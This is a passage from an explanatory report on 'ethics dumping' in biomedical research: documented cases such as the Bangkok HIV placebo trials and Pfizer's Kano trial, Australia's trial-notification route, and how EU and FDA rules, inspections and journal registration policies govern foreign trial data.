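| – EU members before 2004, with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | 32.1% | 19.4% | 29.9% | 24.2% |
| – The ten countries that joined in 2004 | 3.9% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| North America | 42.8% | 31.5% | 54.3% | 36.7% |
| Rest of the world | 20.3% | 37.3% | 10.5% | 28.1% |

North America's share of patients fell about twice as much as Europe's, although the directive did not apply there. Europe's share of sites did not change. Within Europe, research shifted from the older EU members towards the ten new ones. The directive applied there too, so cost or recruitment probably explains that shift better than lighter EU rules do.

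This comparison is crude because only 44 applications from 2005 contributed data, and Europe's share of patients ranged from 29% to 44% in the intervening years. It suggests that research would have spread to other regions even without the directive, but it cannot show whether the directive sped up that spread. A sudden change in one country can provide a clearer test, as in India, where the number of trials fell after the government tightened the rules in 2013.

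### Australia's notification route

Australia attracts early trials partly because of its rules, and few people consider those trials unethical. Its Clinical Trial Notification scheme began in 1991. According to a review for the country's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the company sends the trial plan and scientific data directly to the hospital or other institution that will run the trial. An ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics. Once the institution approves the trial, the company notifies the TGA and can begin.

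The TGA does not evaluate the data before a trial starts, although it receives reports of serious unexpected side effects and can stop a trial. Companies can instead choose a route on which the TGA reviews the data, but hardly any do. Policinska and Cecchele (2026), in *Clinical Trials and Good Clinical Practice*, report that the TGA approved only two trials that way in the previous year.

Early critics doubted that the scheme would protect participants or that ethics committees could handle the extra work. A 1993 review recommended keeping it but said it was too early for firm conclusions. After another review in 1998, Australia kept the fast route, but new legislation let the TGA demand trial documents and inspect trials, and made GCP compulsory.

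American companies go to Australia mainly to save time, according to IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to allow a scheme like Australia's. It estimates that getting from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose takes about 26.5 months in the United States and 19 in Australia. The FDA's review takes only 30 days. Most of the difference arises earlier, when American companies produce detailed evidence on how they make the drug. Australian hospitals also use a standard contract, while each American hospital negotiates its own.

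Australian Phase I trials cost roughly 28% less before tax incentives, and companies without revenue can claim a 43.5% refund on research spending. But the time saved may be worth more than either. IFP estimates that a typical young company spends about $2 million a month, so reaching the first dose 7.5 months sooner would save about $15 million. That is more than twice the $6.6 million IFP estimates for an expensive American Phase I trial. The effects of lighter rules, speed and cost are hard to separate because the rules affect how long a trial takes, which in turn affects its cost.

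These figures are based largely on interviews with executives and investors, who would benefit from faster approval. IFP acknowledges that the two countries' written standards are similar. American companies often do more than the FDA requires, because its guidance is vague and an objection could delay them for months. Some companies may therefore be moving research abroad to escape uncertainty about the rules.

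IFP states that Australia exempts Phase I trials from good manufacturing practice, the quality standard for making medicines. But Policinska and Cecchele, who work at Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, say that products for first tests in people do not need a manufacturing licence but must still meet the standard. If so, companies save on licensing and paperwork, and participants keep more protection than IFP's account implies.

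IFP reports no sign of worse safety outcomes in more than 18,000 Australian trials since 2006. But serious harm is rare in early trials, so a modest difference between Australia and the United States could go unnoticed. The ethical objection to moving trials to Australia is weak mainly because an independent committee reviews each trial and GCP applies. American reviewers would probably have allowed many of the same trials after a longer wait. In the invented placebo case, however, the home committee had refused the design.

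The movement of trials abroad has already changed US policy. North American biotechnology companies sponsor 42% of Australia's Phase I cancer trials, and in June 2026 HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer to bring such work back. Under one pilot, outside research institutions would help companies prepare and check their applications, though the FDA would still review every one. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reports that officials plan to choose the institutions by the end of 2026 and accept the first applications in 2027. Loosening requirements to win back business fits the first step of a race to the bottom, but it could equally be a sensible reform if the dropped requirements were delaying trials without protecting anyone.

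## Documented cases of ethics dumping in biomedicine

Researchers rely on case reports to find out whether moving a study abroad harmed anyone. Each report reconstructs a single study from trial plans, consent forms, letters and interviews. In some cases, the sponsor seems to have gone abroad to do research that its own country would not allow. In others, researchers went abroad because of the disease they were studying, and standards fell after they arrived.

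### Placebo trials of HIV drugs in pregnancy

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that zidovudine (AZT) cut the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies by two thirds. Women took the drug five times a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and received it intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks after birth. The United States adopted this regimen as standard care the same year. It cost about $800 a mother, which most poorer countries could not afford, and many of their clinics could not give the intravenous dose.

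Researchers therefore tested shorter, cheaper courses against a placebo in Thailand and sub-Saharan Africa. Studdert and Brennan (1998), in *Clinical trials in developing countries*, count at least nine such trials funded by the American government, five by other governments and one by the United Nations AIDS programme.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a placebo-controlled trial of zidovudine in Bangkok with Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* reports that 397 pregnant women with HIV enrolled between May 1996 and December 1997. The trial randomly assigned 198 of them to take zidovudine tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, and 199 to take a placebo. By February 1998, 17 children in the zidovudine group and 35 in the placebo group had tested positive for HIV,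 for estimated transmission risks of 9.2% and 18.6%. The short course cost about $50 per mother and roughly halved transmission, although with so few infections the true reduction could have been anywhere from 15% to 71%.

By then, American researchers could hardly have used a placebo at home. Two similar studies under way in the United States gave all participants access to zidovudine and other HIV drugs. Poverty, more than lax review, made the placebo study possible in Thailand. Committees in Thailand and at CDC approved the plan, the women gave written consent, and a monitoring board that included a senior Thai health official followed the results.

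The trials became a public controversy in September 1997, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an article calling them unethical. An accompanying editorial compared them to the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers followed poor Black men with syphilis and left them untreated long after penicillin became available. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison.

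Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two American agencies behind the trials, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that nobody had shown the long regimen to work in poorer countries, that these countries could not afford it, and that a placebo group would give a definite answer where the drug was needed. Other defenders added that a placebo trial needs fewer participants and finishes sooner.

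This defence depends on what a health ministry needed to know. A ministry that could not afford the long course had to decide whether the short one was better than nothing, and a trial comparing the two courses would have shown only how much worse the short one was. The Bangkok results give this argument some support. The short course cut transmission by 51%, compared with 66% for the long course in the earlier trial, so a direct comparison might well have found the short course inferior.

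Comparing the treated women with past patients would have been unreliable too, because it could have made a useless drug look mildly effective. In 1993 and 1994, 24.2% of untreated women in the same hospitals had passed on the virus, but only 18.6% of the placebo group did, and CDC could not explain the difference.

The ethics committee at Harvard's school of public health rejected a placebo design for another trial in Thailand. The researchers instead compared three short courses of treatment with one close to the American regimen, and the committee and the investigators agreed that this design could meet the study's main goals. The committee had also heard that Thailand might soon make such a regimen widely available. The claim that a placebo was necessary therefore looks weaker for Thailand than for the poorest African countries.

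Accounts also conflict on what the host countries wanted. Time reported that African researchers had sought American sponsorship for the trials. But a January 1995 CDC memo, quoted in Public Citizen's *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies*, records that some Ivorian physicians on the project did "not feel comfortable with the use of placebo". Peter Lurie, one of the trials' main critics, suggested that local scientists who agreed may have thought the alternative was no trial.

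Investigators in Ethiopia dropped the placebo in October 1997. When the Bangkok results came in the following February, CDC began offering the short course to every woman in its trial in Côte d'Ivoire. CDC's *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998) stressed that the research was not meant to serve American needs, since American women already had the better regimen. These trials can defensibly be called ethics dumping, because the sponsors' own country would not have accepted the design. But they are the hardest of the well-known cases to condemn, because the people who stood to benefit lived in countries like those where the trials took place.

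### Pfizer's meningitis trial in Kano

In 1996, Pfizer tested the antibiotic Trovan in Kano, in northern Nigeria, during the country's worst recorded meningitis epidemic. The company was still developing the drug and expected to sell it in the United States. According to Pfizer's *Trovan, Kano State Civil Case*, a 2007 summary of its defence in court, its team treated about 200 children at the city's Infectious Disease Hospital. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic.

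In Pfizer's 1996 drug trial in Nigeria, five children died after receiving Trovan and six died after receiving ceftriaxone. Others developed arthritis, though no evidence showed that the drug had caused it. These figures appear in *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, a Washington Post account, carried by Deseret News, of a confidential report by a panel of Nigerian medical experts. Families of the children sued in the United States, and the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* sets out their allegations, most of which Pfizer disputes.

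| Point | The panel's findings or the families' allegations | Pfizer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian permission | The panel found that Pfizer never obtained it. | Nigeria's drug agency wrote on 20 March 1996 that investigators could legally use the drug. |
| Ethics review | The Kano doctor listed as principal investigator wrote the approval letter after the trial and backdated it. | Nigerian law did not require ethics approval. The letter was "incorrect", but Pfizer had believed the procedure was proper. |
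| Consent | The panel found no record that anyone told families about an experiment. | Local nurses explained the trial in Hausa, and parents agreed orally. |
| Dose of ceftriaxone | The families allege that Pfizer gave a third of the recommended dose to make Trovan look better. | Smaller injections hurt less, and the dose was still about 620 times what kills the bacteria. |
| Who ran the trial | The panel found that Pfizer's American office did, and that the Kano doctor led it "only by name". | The Kano doctor was principal investigator and did ward rounds twice a day. |

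Pfizer also argues that Trovan saved lives, citing a survival rate of 94.4% when the rate across Nigeria was below 90%. That comparison is weak because the national figure probably includes many patients who reached a hospital late or never. Comparing the two groups in the trial is fairer, but the difference between five deaths and six is too small to show that either drug was better. The panel found that the trial had compromised the care of two children. One, a ten-year-old girl, stayed on Trovan for three days while her condition worsened, and died without receiving any other antibiotic.

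Pfizer probably chose Kano because of the epidemic, not to avoid American rules. Epidemics of this kind strike a belt of countries south of the Sahara, so a company that wanted to test a drug during one had to go there. American rules also applied to the trial. The FDA required companies seeking approval to show that an ethics committee had reviewed their foreign trials in advance, and Pfizer gave it the backdated letter. The hospital had no ethics committee in March 1996, and the letterhead did not exist until months after the trial. Enforcing the American rule therefore depended on a document from the place where oversight was weakest.

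Doctors Without Borders' *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* confirms that the charity was treating children at the same hospital with an approved antibiotic. The families allege that nobody told them they could have this alternative free of charge.

The FDA approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for American children. In 1999, it severely restricted the drug's use after reports of liver damage and deaths. Pfizer later settled with Kano State while denying wrongdoing.

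### Cervical screening in India and placebos in psychiatry

Between 1998 and 2015, three trials in India compared cervical cancer screening methods with no screening. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) lists the sponsors as the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation. According to The Conversation, 254 of the 141,000 unscreened women died of cervical cancer.

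An American ethics committee would not have allowed an unscreened control group, because effective screening methods had existed for decades. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that the trials in India were not subject to legal oversight and lacked informed consent.

Defenders of the design argue that India had no national screening programme, so women in the control group received the care they would have had anyway. Some add that a foreign-funded study may be the only health care a poor patient can get, so half of the participants benefit without leaving the rest worse off. The Conversation rejects this as a double standard. The Declaration of Helsinki allows researchers to withhold a proven treatment only if participants run no risk of serious or irreversible harm, and untreated cervical cancer plainly causes such harm.

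The 254 deaths are an upper limit on the harm, because screening would have prevented some of them but not all. The "usual care" argument resembles the one for the HIV trials, but it is weaker here. The Bangkok trial took less than two years, and its sponsor stopped using placebos elsewhere once the trial produced an answer. The Indian trials spanned 17 years, and over that long a period it becomes harder to justify continuing to observe unscreened women when researchers could detect the disease cheaply.

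AstraZeneca's trials of the antipsychotic Seroquel are closer to the hypothetical placebo case, in which a company goes abroad after a refusal at home. Patients with schizophrenia or acute mania received a placebo although effective drugs existed. The trials took place almost exclusively in poorer countries, including India, Malaysia, South Africa and the Philippines. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues, relying on a 2008 report by Schipper and Weyzig, attribute the choice of countries to strict laws in the EU and the United States.

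The usual argument for placebos in psychiatry is that many patients improve without an active drug, so a trial that only compares two drugs may not show that either works. American researchers sometimes run placebo trials in psychiatry too, so the home rules probably set strict conditions rather than banning them. The choice of countries fits the claim that AstraZeneca was avoiding those conditions, but the company could also have been looking for low costs and patients who had taken few drugs.

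In 2010 Merck began using the same design to test the antipsychotic Saphris on adolescents with schizophrenia in several countries. In Argentina, according to People's Health Movement's *The Ethical Cost of Offshoring Clinical Trials*, the researchers took many participants off all their medication, including antidepressants, and gave them a placebo. The country's regulator suspended the trial after an anonymous whistle-blower reported it. People's Health Movement is an activist network critical of drug companies' conduct, and it draws heavily on investigations by another campaign group, the Berne Declaration.

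### Edited embryos and unapproved gene therapies

The best-known recent experiment of this kind involved a scientist working in his own country, China. In 2018 He Jiankui used CRISPR, a technique for altering DNA, on two human embryos, hoping to make the resulting twins resistant to HIV. Scientists widely agreed at the time that nobody should do this, partly because the children could pass on any mistakes to their descendants. In January 2019 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that investigators had found He used a forged ethics certificate to recruit eight couples. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

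The charge of ethics dumping concerns an American scientist who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate and allegedly advised on the project. According to *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021), the experiment could not have taken place in the United States, and the American lost his job over the allegations. He Jiankui himself did not choose a lenient host country, so his case is better evidence of how easily a determined researcher could deceive reviewers than of the appeal of Chinese law.

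Some companies now discuss embryo editing openly. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company cannot get permission however good its data are. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with about $30 million in funding, had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible location. Preventive has said it is still doing laboratory research and will not proceed unless it can show the method is safe.

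If a company did succeed in editing embryos abroad, the home country could not respond by closing its market, as it can with a drug. No government could reasonably refuse a child entry because a foreign clinic had edited the embryo.

A 2013 Honduran law let privately run zones such as Próspera, on the island of Roatán, write many of their own business regulations, and clinics there can sell therapies that the FDA has not approved. Minicircle, an American start-up, has charged about $25,000 for a gene therapy meant to raise levels of follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Its customers are mostly well-off foreign adults who travel there by choice, so the ethical problem is different from the one in Kano. They may be paying for a treatment that does not work, but nobody has used their poverty to recruit them.

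The zone's legal position is precarious. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and in September 2024 the country's Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating after the ruling, arguing that investment treaties and earlier guarantees protected it. Its American parent company pursued an arbitration claim of nearly $11 billion against Honduras. A company that moves there for its rules therefore risks losing them if the government succeeds in abolishing them.

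### What researchers did in 28 cases

Schroeder and colleagues tried to find out what leads researchers from rich countries into ethics dumping. They studied 28 published cases, half from a book of case studies and half from a 2016 workshop in Mumbai. Two team members sorted the cases independently, then agreed on six categories of attitude and conduct.

Six of the 28 are examples of good practice, classified by the problem the researchers avoided. The table counts only the other 22.

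| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Double standards | 7 | A British scientist experimented on wild-caught primates in Kenya. |
| Lack of due diligence | 5 | School heads and hostel wardens consented to a vaccine study on behalf of teenage girls in India. |
| Unfair benefits or burdens | 5 | An American university exported blood samples from Chinese villagers, who got a meal and up to $3 each. |
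| Patronising conduct | 3 | An American university developed a vitamin-enriched banana for Uganda, which already had richer varieties. |
| Culturally inappropriate conduct | 2 | Geneticists published details about the San people of Namibia without their community's approval. |
| Lack of transparency | 0 | Only good-practice cases fell into this category. |

Only the cases of double standards resemble moving work to escape a home rule, and some of those fit poorly. One discusses the risks of CRISPR rather than a particular study. In another, Indian law was stricter than European law because it required companies to finish testing a drug for cancer risk before starting large trials. The primate research is the clearest example. The scientist accepted that Britain would not have allowed it, and British law also prohibits the use of wild-caught primates.

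In most of the other cases, researchers had assumed they knew what a community needed, failed to consult it, or kept most of the benefits. A law against circumvention would have done little to prevent these cases. Schroeder and colleagues think close collaboration with local researchers and communities is the best remedy, and they consider ingrained blind spots harder to correct than deliberate offshoring. They don't present their categories as definitive. All four also helped write an international code of conduct against ethics dumping, so they already had a view of what had gone wrong when they examined the cases.

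### Steps that recur

Although the cases differ in motive, the sponsor usually works through an intermediary whom patients trust. People's Health Movement describes how sponsors and CROs pay doctors to recruit their own patients. In a GlaxoSmithKline vaccine trial in Argentina, doctors with monthly salaries of about $1,200 to $1,400 earned $350 for each baby they enrolled. Some Ukrainian doctors told patients that they were joining a humanitarian programme with free treatment. Using an intermediary also makes it harder to tell who is responsible, as in Kano, where Pfizer and the Nigerian panel disagreed about who had been in charge.

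Ethics review is often weak, or researchers bypass it. In Russia and Ukraine, doctors running trials have sat on the committees that approve them. In Argentina, two committees approved 80% of trials, and a sponsor refused by one committee could apply to others until one approved. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, one team carried out a study before seeking local approval. Chairs of Kenyan committees have met foreign researchers who insisted that approval from a rich country was enough.

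Trial participants often have few other options for medical care. Around 2004, about ten drug companies began trials at a hospital in Bhopal reserved for survivors of the 1984 gas disaster. The drugs were not for the survivors' injuries, and many patients did not know they were in a trial. Even if researchers explain a study properly, consent is less meaningful when joining is the only way to see a doctor.

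The results or profits often go to another country. Pfizer submitted the Kano data to the FDA, and an American drug company claimed patents based on the Chinese villagers' genetic information. The HIV trials are an exception, because the short course was of no use to women in rich countries. When results go to a rich country, its regulators and journals can refuse them.

These cases don't show how common ethics dumping is, because they are only the ones that someone exposed. The Kano trial became widely known through a year-long newspaper investigation, and the Nigerian report on it stayed confidential for five years until a source leaked it. The families' lawyer believed that only three copies existed, one of which had reportedly gone missing from a government safe. The British press uncovered the primate research, and the Saphris trial in Argentina might have continued if a whistle-blower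 had not come forward. Any collection of cases would miss similar studies in places without inquisitive reporters.

The published cases are probably more serious than the average breach, because minor ones attract less attention. They also overrepresent places where someone looked for breaches, such as India, the source of most of the workshop's cases. Official death counts don't correct these biases. India recorded about 2,600 deaths among 40,000 trial participants between 2005 and 2012, but many participants may already have been seriously ill, and investigators could rarely establish the cause of death. They linked 22 deaths to the tested drugs in 2010 and 16 in 2011.

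## Controls applied where results are sold, funded or published

A government that cannot stop a trial abroad may still be able to make its results worthless. Regulators can disregard the data when the company applies to sell the drug, journals can decline to publish them, and funders can withhold money. None of this requires the host country's consent, although inspectors usually need its permission to check what happened at the hospital.

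### Market access under EU law

EU medicines law is a clear example of territorial extension. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), which covers medicines that the EU authorises centrally, works in four steps:

1. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency.
2. The company includes a statement that any trials outside the EU met the ethical requirements of the EU's Clinical Trials Directive.
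3. A committee at the agency verifies the documents and gives its opinion within 210 days. The regulation's preamble adds that someone should check whether foreign trials followed GCP and equivalent ethical requirements.
4. The European Commission decides. It must refuse if the company has not shown the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, or if the documents are incorrect. A refusal bars the medicine from the whole EU.

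Mistreatment of participants is not itself a ground for refusal, and the preamble calls for decisions on scientific criteria, "to the exclusion of economic and other considerations". The ethical condition therefore works mainly through the required statement. A company that mistreated participants cannot truthfully make the statement, and if it makes a false one, its documents are incorrect. But the committee still has to discover the falsehood, and the backdated approval letter from Kano shows that a false document can get into an application.

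The agency's later guidance gave more direct ethical grounds for rejecting data. According to Manufacturing Chemist's *EMA lays down standards for non-EU clinical trials*, regulators should reject data if poor practice significantly affected participants' rights, safety or well-being. They should also disregard any trial whose plan never went to an independent ethics committee.

Regulation 536/2014 replaced the directive and has applied since January 2022. References to the directive in other EU laws now point to the regulation, which also introduced an earlier check. A company that cites a foreign trial when applying to run a new one in the EU must show that the foreign trial followed equivalent principles on participants' rights and safety and on reliable data. For more recent trials, the company must also have entered the trial in a public register before it began. Regulators must disregard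 data that fail these conditions, so a badly run early trial can hold up a drug years before the company tries to sell it.

Little evidence exists on what these laws changed abroad. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues, who also note the lack of data on the laws' global effect, consider it reasonable to assume that they gave an extra layer of protection to participants such as the African patients in the agency's figures. Those figures count the people the law was meant to cover but don't measure how researchers treated them. When the European Commission (2012) proposed the new regulation, it credited the old directive with important improvements in the safety and ethics of trials and the reliability of their data, but it was describing trials inside the EU. A fair test would compare trials meant for the European market with similar trials in the same countries that were not meant for it.

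Defenders of territorial extension argue that Europeans are taking responsibility for harm they may cause abroad. The objection that territorial extension displaces other countries' laws seems weaker for medicines than for airlines, because a company can usually follow both the host country's law and good clinical practice (GCP).

### The American rule on foreign trials

The American rule, 21 CFR 312.120, applies to foreign trials that a company ran without first filing an investigational new drug application (IND). The FDA set out the rule's present form in *Human Subject Protection* (2008). The agency accepts such a trial as support for a drug only if the trial was well designed and conducted, it followed good clinical practice (GCP), and the agency can check the data on site if necessary. Under the rule, GCP includes approval by an independent ethics committee before the trial, continuing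 review during it, and freely given consent, with narrow exceptions for emergencies.

The company must document all this afterwards. It submits the investigators' qualifications, a description of the facilities, the trial plan and results, the name of the ethics committee and a summary of its decision. It must also explain how researchers obtained consent, what incentives they offered, and how the company monitored the trial. The FDA can waive any of these requirements on request.

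If a trial fails the conditions, the FDA still examines its data for evidence of harm. The results can count against the drug but not in its favour. This seems a sensible compromise, because ignoring such evidence would punish the company by putting future patients at risk.

Until 2008, a foreign trial had to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or the host country's law, whichever protected participants more. The FDA replaced the declaration with good clinical practice (GCP) for several reasons. GCP is more detailed about who must monitor a trial and report harm, and the agency expected it to improve the data. The World Medical Association could also revise the declaration without the FDA's agreement, which might confuse companies. The American government did not fully support the 2000 revision, partly because of what it said about placebos.

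Several of the 32 comments on the proposal opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the American rule referred specifically to the 1989 text, so later revisions could not alter American law. This is a good answer to the worry about losing control, but not to the argument about data quality. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports that health advocates thought the new rule weakened ethical protection.

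The advocates were probably right about trial design, even if GCP improved record-keeping. Under the 1989 declaration, every patient in a study, including those in a control group, should be assured of the best proven treatment. The FDA's definition of GCP has no such requirement. In the hypothetical placebo case, the company could satisfy the current rule despite the home committee's refusal, as long as a host committee approved the trial, participants consented and the records were in order.

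The older wording was no guarantee either. In 2001, while it was still in force, FDA staff discussed a plan to test Surfaxin, a drug for a sometimes fatal lung condition in premature babies, in four Latin American countries. According to Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013), half of several hundred babies would have received a placebo, although four similar drugs already on the American market reduced deaths by about a third. The company also planned a European study in which every baby would get an effective drug. Public Citizen wrote to the US health secretary in February 2001, and three months later the company agreed to treat all the babies in Latin America.

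This is one of the few cases in which pressure from the sponsor's side clearly improved the treatment of participants. It worked because outsiders learned of the plan before the trial began. A campaign group's protest, and perhaps the risk of bad publicity, is a more likely explanation for the improvement than the FDA's rule on foreign data.

Often nobody in the United States learns about an early drug trial abroad in time to intervene. If a company runs the trial without an IND, the FDA has no authority to oversee it while it is under way. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that early trials can carry more risk because few people have taken the drug before, and that healthy volunteers don't benefit medically. UConn Today's *The FDA's Lax Oversight of Research in Developing Countries Can Do Harm*, by a researcher who studied the issue, adds that a company can submit the trials that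 went well and leave out the rest. Conditions on submitted data don't apply to the trials it leaves out.

### How often inspectors visit

For applications it approved in fiscal year 2008, the FDA inspected investigators at 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 domestic sites (1.9%), so the domestic rate was almost three times as high. After adjusting for other differences between trials, the inspector general's office found that the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect a domestic site. UConn Today gives a ratio of 27, which matches neither figure.

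The FDA inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved. Those 52 countries had supplied 21% of all participants. They included Peru, which had the fourth-largest enrolment at 13,628 people, but also Denmark and Norway, so the agency was not overlooking only poorer countries.

Inspections cost about $40,000 each, at home or abroad. The greater obstacles to foreign visits were visas, translators and time. Inspectors generally had one week, including travel, and could not easily stay longer if they found something wrong. According to UConn Today, the FDA proposed in 2017 that companies pay a fee to fund inspections in developing countries, but the companies refused.

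A low inspection rate can still deter a company with many sites. If the FDA had chosen foreign sites at random in 2008, a company using 100 of them would have had about an even chance of at least one inspection, while a company using only one would have had a chance of less than 1%. In practice, the agency favoured sites with many participants, so a small foreign trial was even less likely to be inspected.

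Most inspections also happen after the company has applied for approval, when participants have usually finished the trial. An inspector who then finds forged consent forms can keep the data out of the application, but the participants have already taken part without consenting. Such inspections can protect participants only through deterrence, which nobody can observe directly.

The number of inspections has since fallen and partly recovered. Inspections of clinical research on drugs peaked in fiscal year 2017, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. FDA officials blamed the later decline on the pandemic and a shortage of investigators. Between fiscal year 2018 and July 2023, the agency failed to finish about 30% of one common type of inspection on time.

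FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* give more recent counts for all the products the agency regulates. The table shows the inspections it classified each year. Bioequivalence studies test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original.

| Fiscal year | Inspections of clinical investigators | Of which most serious class | Inspections of bioequivalence studies | Of which most serious class |
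|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 5 | 208 | 2 |
| 2021 | 437 | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| 2022 | 504 | 9 | 42 | 2 |
| 2023 | 681 | 9 | 133 | 3 |
| 2024 | 609 | 15 | 137 | 1 |

These counts combine domestic and foreign inspections and omit the number of sites that the FDA could have inspected, so they cannot show whether the foreign rate is still below 1%. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports that the total number of research inspections rose from around 650 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, but that total includes inspections of laboratories and of the monitoring of drugs already on sale.

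GAO found that only 3% of drug research inspections between 2012 and 2020 ended in a serious finding. This could mean that most sites behave well, but some FDA investigators told GAO they were frustrated when problems they had found, such as researchers ignoring the trial plan, did not lead to a more serious classification. GAO interviewed only 15 of about 100 investigators, so their complaints may not be typical.

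The classifications also do not separate harm to participants from poor paperwork. The FDA's list of common problems includes faulty consent and unreported side effects alongside incomplete records, but the agency does not publish how often each occurred. A fall in violations could therefore mean that participants were treated better or only that record-keeping improved.

In September 2026 four senior FDA officials promised more foreign inspections, including of early trials. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* links the announcement to three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China. After the deaths, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese data from any site it had not recently audited. The officials instead warned companies to "think again" before relying on sites that the agency had been unable to inspect. According to Applied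 Clinical Trials, the FDA can exclude invalid data and withdraw an approval if the remaining evidence is too weak.

The FDA's access to foreign trial sites depends partly on the host government. The agency has had an office in Beijing since 2008, and *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes three inspections in China for a trial conducted only there that supported an approval in April 2025. The firm warns that political friction could make such visits harder. The FDA plans to publicise cases in which a site admits inspectors only on terms the agency cannot accept.

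The effect of the new inspections will be hard to isolate because the agency is also trying to speed up early trials at home and has proposed halving the application fee for some drugs with early American trials. If companies bring trials back to the United States after 2027, they may be responding to the lower fee or the shorter wait.

### Rejected data and suspended medicines

Regulators have rejected foreign data on a large scale from contract research organizations (CROs) that test generic drugs. Bioequivalence studies of generics are usually small and use healthy volunteers, and drug companies often hire CROs in India to run them. One CRO may test products for many companies, so a single failed inspection can affect hundreds of medicines.

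In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a contract research organization in Hyderabad, and found that staff had manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in some studies over at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that the site had tested. Over 300 had enough supporting data from elsewhere to stay on the market. In 2015 the agency recommended suspending about 700 others until the companies selling them supplied new evidence, though countries could delay the suspension of critical medicines. The agency found no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

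After finding irregularities at an inspection of Synchron Research Services, a CRO in Ahmedabad, the FDA told drug companies in September 2021 to repeat the studies that Synchron had run for them. The European agency reached a similar conclusion in May 2022. It found no adequate data from other sources for around 100 medicines, including some still awaiting approval, and recommended suspending those already authorised.

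These penalties fell on the companies that had hired the CROs, and gave them a strong commercial reason to check their contractors. The penalties do not show whether other CROs improved. The Synchron case might suggest that the GVK suspensions did not deter other CROs, but some of the Synchron studies may predate 2015. More cases could also mean that inspectors had become better at finding problems. The Indian government also postponed trade talks with the EU in protest at the GVK decision.

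The suspensions mainly protected the reliability of evidence. In a bioequivalence study, an electrocardiogram helps show whether a volunteer is healthy enough to take part, and has little to do with how the body absorbs the drug. Faked recordings may therefore have put volunteers at risk, but suspending the medicines did not help those volunteers. Companies that wanted to return to the market also had to test new ones.

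GAO found that US regulations for bioequivalence studies do not require researchers to follow the study plan or keep certain records, which limits the FDA's ability to cite serious violations. The FDA has begun to revise the regulations. The share of bioequivalence inspections with lesser violations rose from 19% in 2020 to 46% in 2024, although this may be because the agency chose riskier sites.

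UConn Today reports that the number of drugs later withdrawn or given serious new warnings rose from 21 per 100 approved before 2012 to 27 per 100 approved afterwards, as trials were moving abroad. This may be a broader sign that data quality suffered, but the timing is weak evidence because the FDA could also have changed how quickly it approved drugs or how readily it issued warnings.

### Trial registration as a condition of publication

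Researchers everywhere want to publish in the leading medical journals, so these journals can influence trials even in hospitals they have no power to inspect. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public register. Researchers had to register trials starting after 1 July 2005 before enrolling anyone, and had until 13 September that year to register trials already under way. The editors wanted to stop companies from hiding trials with disappointing results.

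*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose 73% in about five months, from 13,153 before the policy took effect to 22,714 afterwards. The timing makes the journals' rule the most likely cause, but companies were under other pressure too. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trial results on an antidepressant, and the company agreed to publish more of its data. Many of the new entries were for existing trials, so the increase does not mean that researchers were running more trials.

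Compliance was much weaker at the level of individual papers. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials published in 2008 in three medical specialties. Only 147 (45.5%) had both registered before the trial ended and clearly specified a main outcome, the result by which researchers would judge the treatment. Another 89 were not registered. Among the 147 properly registered trials, 46 showed some discrepancy between the registered outcome and the published one. The journals could have refused many of these papers under their own policy, but they published them.

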